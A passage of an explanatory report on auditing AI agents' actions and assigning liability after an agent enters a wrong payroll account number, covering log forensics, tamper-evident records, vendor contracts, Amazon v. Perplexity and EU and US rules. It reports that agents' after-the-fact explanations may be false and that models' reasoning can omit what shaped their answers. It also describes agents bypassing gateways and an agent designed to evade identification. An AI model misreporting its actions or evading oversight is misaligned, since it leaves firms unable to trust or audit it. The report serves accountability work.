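Both experiments used the research team's own tools, and nobody has yet used them to fully audit one working system. Nian and colleagues also propose an "Auditability Card", on which a vendor would answer a question about each dimension and say what happens when logs are missing. According to their sample card, Aegis has no built-in way to recover from missing logs. A firm could ask an agent vendor the same questions before buying.

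### What survives on the agent's own computer

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and instruct through chat applications. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared the copies to see which files had changed.

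The conversation transcripts were the richest source, containing the user's messages and each tool call with its values and result. Deleting a conversation only renames its file. Each call has an identifier that also appears in OpenClaw's runtime log, so an investigator can match the two. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may mean someone altered the transcript.

The runtime log is much easier to lose. When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old. If the ten-person firm used OpenClaw and the office manager restarted it on Monday to investigate, the restart would delete Saturday's log.

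Transcripts can also be misleading about who gave an instruction. When OpenClaw's main agent hands work to a helper, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as coming from the "user". Someone who reads only that file might blame an employee for the main agent's request.

Gruber and Hilgert also found that the same request could leave different traces. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of tasks that it checks periodically. They could not make it behave identically even when they held constant everything they could control. So if someone repeated the payroll task on Monday and the agent entered the right account number, that would not show that it had entered the right one on Saturday.

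### Asking the agent why

If the office manager asked the agent on Monday why it had changed the number, the agent would write a new explanation from whatever remained of the conversation, and a wrong explanation could sound as convincing as a correct one.

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which is better evidence than a later explanation. But Gruber and Hilgert point out that the providers of models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries of this reasoning instead of the full text. They also cite studies, including some by AI companies, in which models often failed to mention information that had shaped their answers. Investigators can use a reasoning summary to decide where to look, but they should not treat it as conclusive.

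In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a logging system that records the action the agent proposed, the checks it went through, what ran and what changed. They leave out the model's reasoning, arguing that it varies between models and versions and may contain private information, and that the model provider may forbid customers to log it.

A record of what the agent read and sent is stronger evidence than the agent's explanation. If a complete transcript shows the wrong number in an email the agent read and then in its call to the payroll application, the firm knows where the number came from. If the number doesn't appear in anything the agent read, an explanation that attributes it to an email is probably false.

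### Shared traces and gateways

A shared trace standard would solve the matching problem most directly. Software companies already use distributed tracing to follow a request through many programs. Each step has an identifier and a pointer to the step that caused it. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) adapts this to agents with a tree of steps that preserves attribution when one agent hands work to another.

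A trace still ends at the first vendor that does not pass the identifier on. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that tracing systems such as OpenTelemetry are designed for a cooperative operator and for logs that the operator can change. This makes them better for finding faults than for settling disputes. The ten-person firm mainly needs to find a fault, so a shared identifier would probably help it more than any of the other remedies.

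A gateway is a program that sits in front of the agent's tools and logs every call in one place, so the firm does not have to wait for each application vendor to improve its log. The delay it adds is unlikely to be an obstacle. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports about 2.7 milliseconds per action, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports about 0.17 milliseconds for all the checks on a request with one tool call. The two systems do different amounts of work, so the figures are not directly comparable.

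Coverage is a bigger problem. *Mandato* (2026) sets the right target of logging every call that the receiving system observes, even if the gateway restarts or partly fails. But an agent that works in the office manager's browser might never use the gateway, which would then have nothing to log. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder has the same limit. They suggest running the gateway on protected hardware that can prove nobody has modified the program, which would make the gateway harder to bypass.

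### Signatures and tamper-evident records

Signed delegation chains strengthen the links between people and agents. *AIP* (2026) proposes them for both MCP calls and calls between agents. If each handoff were signed, the payroll vendor could check the chain itself, which it can't do with the "act" claim alone. But each handoff would make the token longer and slower to check.

A valid signature would still not show that the work the office manager had delegated included changing this employee's account. Nian and colleagues note that delegation tokens cover the moment of authorisation, not everything the agent does afterwards.

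Tamper-evident records protect the log against later changes. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry *eᵢ* contains a fingerprint of the entry before it:

*prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁)*

If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained that entry's fingerprint. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports a similar weakness in its own log, where nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

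Sealing the entries in batches caught all the edits and deletions. Detecting a second, internally consistent version of the log also required publishing each batch's fingerprint on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries. The complete system added about 48 millionths of a second per entry.

But if the payroll application records the office manager's name beside a change the agent made, the hash chain will preserve that mistake. It also can't guarantee the truth of entries written after an attacker has taken over the computer.

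A small firm has little reason to suspect its payroll vendor of rewriting the log, so clearly labelled fields would be more useful to it than protection against tampering. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a text search for a safety check returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of a dedicated field returned only that entry. The comparison favours their system, because they wrote the queries and compared it with a plain text log rather than a mature audit product. Still, a firm without a security team would probably notice this improvement first.

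### The privacy cost

A log detailed enough to explain the wrong bank details might contain the employee's old and new account numbers and a private email thread. Keeping this can conflict with data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require organisations to limit the personal data they hold. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not work out a solution. Correlation identifiers add to the problem because they make it easier for both honest investigators and intrusive employers to assemble everything an employee did through an agent.

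Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the exposure by keeping only fingerprints and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the permanent log. They encrypt the full contents separately, with a different key for each entry. An auditor who needs three entries out of 1,000 receives three keys and cannot read the other 997. However, all the keys in a batch come from one master key, so anyone who obtained it through a court order could read the whole batch.

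The firm could later make the contents unreadable by destroying the keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this would always satisfy the GDPR. Destroying the keys would prevent investigators from using the contents, because the remaining fingerprint would prove only that the entry had existed.

Searching for canaries also affects other customers' privacy. In Chocron and colleagues' method, the model vendor runs the search internally, so the investigator does not see unrelated sessions, but the vendor may have to review false matches. In tests on web pages, a setting that found 96.9% of marked pages also matched 10.6% of unmarked ones. At that rate, a search of 5,000 unrelated sessions would produce about 530 false matches. A stricter setting reduced the false match rate to 2.0%, or about 100 of the 5,000 sessions, but found only 86.3% of marked pages.

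## Who answers for an agent's change

Even if the firm can fully trace how the bank details came to be wrong, it could still face a dispute. The employee wants Friday's wages, the office manager blames the agent, and each vendor can point to its contract. Calling someone "responsible" for the change can mean that they caused it, authorised it, could have prevented it, or are liable for it. Someone is liable if the law or a contract makes them bear the loss.

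Suppose the agent copied an old account number from an email thread during a scheduled payroll task:

| Party | Caused it? | Authorised it? | Could have prevented it? | Liable for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | In part, by scheduling the task | The task, but probably not this account number | Yes, by checking the number or disconnecting the toolkit | Usually only to the employer, if at all |
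| The firm | In part, by using the agent for payroll | Only if its own rules allowed the change | Yes, by having a second person approve new accounts | Yes, because it still owes the wages |
| Agent vendor | In part, because its model chose the number | No | Perhaps, with a better model or a compulsory confirmation | Depends mostly on its contract with the firm |
| Payroll vendor | Only by carrying out a valid request | No, it only checked the token | Perhaps, by holding payments to new accounts | Usually not, unless its own system failed |

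A bad change usually has more than one party behind it. The wrong number reached payroll only because of the combination of the schedule, the model's error and the third-party toolkit that could change bank details, so the toolkit's vendor is a fifth party to the dispute.

Authorisation also depends on the organisation that deploys the agent, which Surapani and colleagues place between the user and the agent. They note that a user may request something the organisation prohibits. If the firm required the owner to approve every new bank account, the agent's change broke that rule even though the office manager's token was valid.

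The firm is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer after the chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to agent vendors as well as their customers.

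### What the contracts say

Anthropic's contracts put most of the responsibility on the customer. An archived version of its consumer terms defines "Actions" as steps Claude takes on a user's behalf, which Anthropic says include "software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". The terms make the user responsible for all Actions. The user also promises to have every permission needed to connect other services, so an office manager who connected payroll without the owner's consent might be breaking that promise. Under the same terms, users use third-party integrations at their own risk, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to contracts.

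The consumer terms cover individual plans such as Pro and Max, while Team and Enterprise customers have commercial terms. Anthropic's 2025 version of the commercial terms for US government buyers makes the customer "responsible for all activity under its account". The commercial terms of May 2026, as ConductAtlas records them, also require the customer to cover Anthropic's losses from certain third-party lawsuits, including those related to data the customer provided. If the employee sued Anthropic over the missing wages, Anthropic might therefore try to recover the cost from the firm.

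Intuit's UK terms for QuickBooks Online make an administrator responsible for additional users' access. A firm that creates a separate user for its agent, to get a clearer audit log, would probably have to answer for that user too. But the clause doesn't fit an agent well, because it treats additional users as Intuit customers who must accept the agreement themselves.

Under Intuit's US terms, a person can accept on a company's behalf, so the office manager may have bound the firm by clicking "agree". Intuit has a separate agreement with developers who build on its platform (Intuit, 2025), but the firm is not a party to it and usually could not enforce it.

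None of these contracts binds the employee, who can still claim the wages from the firm.

### When the application's owner objects

A user may give an agent permission to enter an application whose owner does not want it there. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, US courts are considering whether the user's permission is enough. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to make the agent send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

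Amazon argues that customers cannot grant permission that is Amazon's to give. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that an agent that evades identification interferes with the company's work on security risks. Perplexity says users should be free to choose their AI. It accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, which agents "don't have eyeballs to see" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU, also asked the appeals court to reject Amazon's reading of the law (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*).

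The trial court initially sided with Amazon. On 9 March 2026 it granted a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser, finding that users' permission did not amount to authorisation by Amazon, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

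The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Comet's agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, but the user's own browser sends every request to Amazon. The court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon and the agent is only a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

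The court said it was not deciding whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, such as tort claims (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ for an agent that contacts an application directly from the agent vendor's servers.

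Terms of service can be a serious obstacle. The data company hiQ won an important ruling on anti-hacking law against LinkedIn in the same appeals court, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In the latest ruling, the trial judge cut some of the amended claims but let those about Comet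 on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). If Comet contacts Amazon differently on those devices, the August reasoning may not apply.

Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, in September. Meta had said Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Amazon's complaints were about Meta, but the terms it invoked bind the shopper. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented alongside McCarthy, sees a difficult trade-off because strict terms could expose people to liability for using ordinary software, but Amazon had clearly said it did not want these agents in its store.

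In the ten-person firm, Gusto's own connector raises no such dispute because Gusto offers it and issues the token. If the office manager instead uses a browser agent built like Comet's, the manager's permission seems enough for now to keep the agent's vendor from violating the anti-hacking law, at least in the Ninth Circuit. But the firm may be breaching the payroll vendor's terms if they prohibit agents. The ruling also supports treating the office manager as the person who accessed payroll, but the agent is still a hidden operator if the log shows only the manager's name.

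### What financial-reporting rules require

Companies listed in the US have duties that they cannot sign away in a vendor contract. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires their chief executives and finance chiefs to certify financial reports. Under section 404, management must also assess each year whether internal control over financial reporting is effective. This control includes keeping records that fairly reflect transactions and making sure the company spends money only as management has authorised. If an agent enters invoices or prepares payments, management's assessment must cover it.

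At larger listed companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on these controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, requires the auditor to test a control's design and whether it worked in practice. The auditor can question staff, watch the work, inspect documents or repeat the control, but staff answers alone are not enough evidence.

Suppose a company's control requires a manager to approve every new supplier account before the company pays into it. An auditor might select 25 new accounts and ask for proof of each approval. If the log shows only "integration" beside 20 of them and the company has no other record of approval, the auditor cannot conclude that the control worked. The auditor also has to test whether the log is accurate and complete, or test the controls that make it so. A log that covers the official connector but not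 a second toolkit would probably fail the completeness test.

For conventional software, an auditor may be able to rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the control has not changed since and the company controls access and program changes well. This shortcut suits agents poorly because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs and its vendor can update the model. The company can avoid much of this problem by putting the control outside the agent, for example with a fixed rule in the payment application that blocks payments to unapproved accounts. The auditor can then test that rule regardless of how the agent behaves.

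Sarbanes-Oxley does not specifically require a log to name an agent. A company with an unclear log may still have effective controls if another control, such as a careful bank reconciliation, would catch a serious error in time. Without such a control, the unclear log could be a material weakness, which is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts going unnoticed. If it is, management cannot report that the company's controls are effective.

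Official guidance is slowly catching up with the use of agents. PCAOB staff published observations on generative AI in July 2024, before agents like these were common. Newer PCAOB amendments apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. They cover how auditors use technology to analyse electronic information, but do not set a test for a client's agents. Most listed companies assess their controls using a framework from COSO, a group of accounting and finance bodies. In 2026, COSO published guidance on applying that framework to generative AI.

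The ten-person firm is private, so the certification and section 404 duties do not apply to it. Many smaller listed companies are also exempt from the auditor's opinion on controls, but their management must still assess those controls. If a lender asks the private firm for an audit, the auditor will consider its controls but normally won't give an opinion on them. Some record-keeping rules still apply to private firms. Sarbanes-Oxley made it a crime for anyone to falsify or destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, and US wage law generally requires employers to keep payroll records for three years.

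### When the EU AI Act requires logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Both a system's provider and the organisation that deploys it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act has no general exemption for small firms, and it can apply to a company outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

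Handling staff data does not by itself make an agent high-risk. What matters is the intended use:

| The agent's work | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Enters approved hours or an employee's new address | Not high-risk |
| Flags a missing clock-in for the office manager to check | Probably not high-risk |
| Scores employees' punctuality to help decide who gets a bonus | High-risk |
| Filters job applications or ranks candidates | High-risk |
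| Recommends whom to dismiss | High-risk |

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers recruitment, monitoring workers' performance, allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, and making decisions about promotion, dismissal or working terms. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks on the list, unless the system profiles people. A firm that puts a general-purpose agent to one of these uses may take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the system's intended purpose.

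The customer's credit limit could matter here as well. Assessing an individual's creditworthiness is on the list, while assessing a company's is not.

These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for employment and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including a ban on most systems that infer workers' emotions, which took effect in February 2025.

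The logging duties, even once they apply, may not show that an agent made a change. They cover the AI system's own log and do not require a separate payroll application to name the agent beside a change. The Act sets minimum contents for the logs of certain biometric identification systems, including the people who checked the results, but not for those of employment systems.

### Data-protection duties that apply anyway

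The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers payroll and customer data whether or not an agent is high-risk. If the ten-person firm were in the EU, it would normally be the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. Its payroll vendor would usually be a processor, which handles data on the firm's instructions. The firm would have to limit the personal data it holds, keep that data accurate and secure, and be able to show that it complies.

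The wrong bank details could count as a personal data breach, because the GDPR's definition includes accidental alteration as well as leaks. The firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That may be too little time to collect three vendors' logs, but the firm can report what it knows and add details later. It must document the breach even if it does not have to report it.

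The GDPR also gives the firm some leverage over its vendors. A processor must supply the information needed to show that it meets its duties and must allow audits. This is a better basis for requesting records than a clause that makes the customer responsible for everything, though it does not entitle the firm to a record of every tool call. To rely on these duties, the firm needs the contract that the GDPR requires, and a firm that runs payroll through an individual AI plan may not have one.

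In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's top court held that people, including a firm's own employees, can find out when and why someone consulted their data, though usually not which employee did so. A log that shows only "integration" would not help the firm explain why the data was consulted.

A ten-person US firm usually falls below the thresholds of California's main privacy law. But every state requires firms to notify people of certain data breaches, so a firm whose agent leaks payroll data may still have to tell its employees.

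### Should the company always answer?

There is a strong case for making the deploying company answer for whatever its agent does. It chose the agent, decided what the agent could access and benefits from its work. Surapani and colleagues likewise assign operational responsibility to the organisation that sets the agent's policies and provides its credentials. The employee should not have to work out whose program failed before getting paid. A firm that could blame its vendors would also have less reason to restrict permissions or check new account numbers.

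The firm cannot control everything it would have to answer for. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find that controls move beyond a deploying organisation's reach as its agents work across organisational boundaries. They studied interactions between several agents, but a firm with one agent and four application vendors has a similar problem. It cannot make QuickBooks name the app behind a change, and on a small plan it cannot get the session records that Anthropic offers to Enterprise customers. If the firm always bears the whole loss, its vendors have little financial reason to fix either gap.

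Vendors can reasonably argue that they shouldn't be liable for an agent's change because they don't know what each customer wants. An application vendor cannot tell whether a high credit limit is a mistake or a reward for a loyal customer. If it had to pay for every bad change, it might close its connectors to outside agents or charge much more for them. This argument is much weaker against making vendors responsible for recording the change, because a vendor can log which connector raised a limit without knowing why.

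European law already has ways to divide responsibility like this. Under the GDPR, an injured person can claim full compensation from any controller or processor that is responsible for the damage, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or departed from the controller's lawful instructions.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a producer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the producer fails to do so. The directive would not help with the missing wages, because it does not cover purely financial losses, but contracts for business software could adopt the same principle.

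The fairest arrangement is probably for the firm to pay the employee immediately and then recover part of the cost from any vendor that failed to keep or supply a record it controlled. If the trace shows that the agent copied the wrong number, the firm should bear most of the loss, because it left the toolkit connected and didn't have anyone check the new account. If the firm can't tell a mistake from a theft because the toolkit's vendor won't provide its log, that vendor should bear some of the cost. A ten-person firm can't negotiate such terms, so they would have to come from legislation or vendors' standard contracts.
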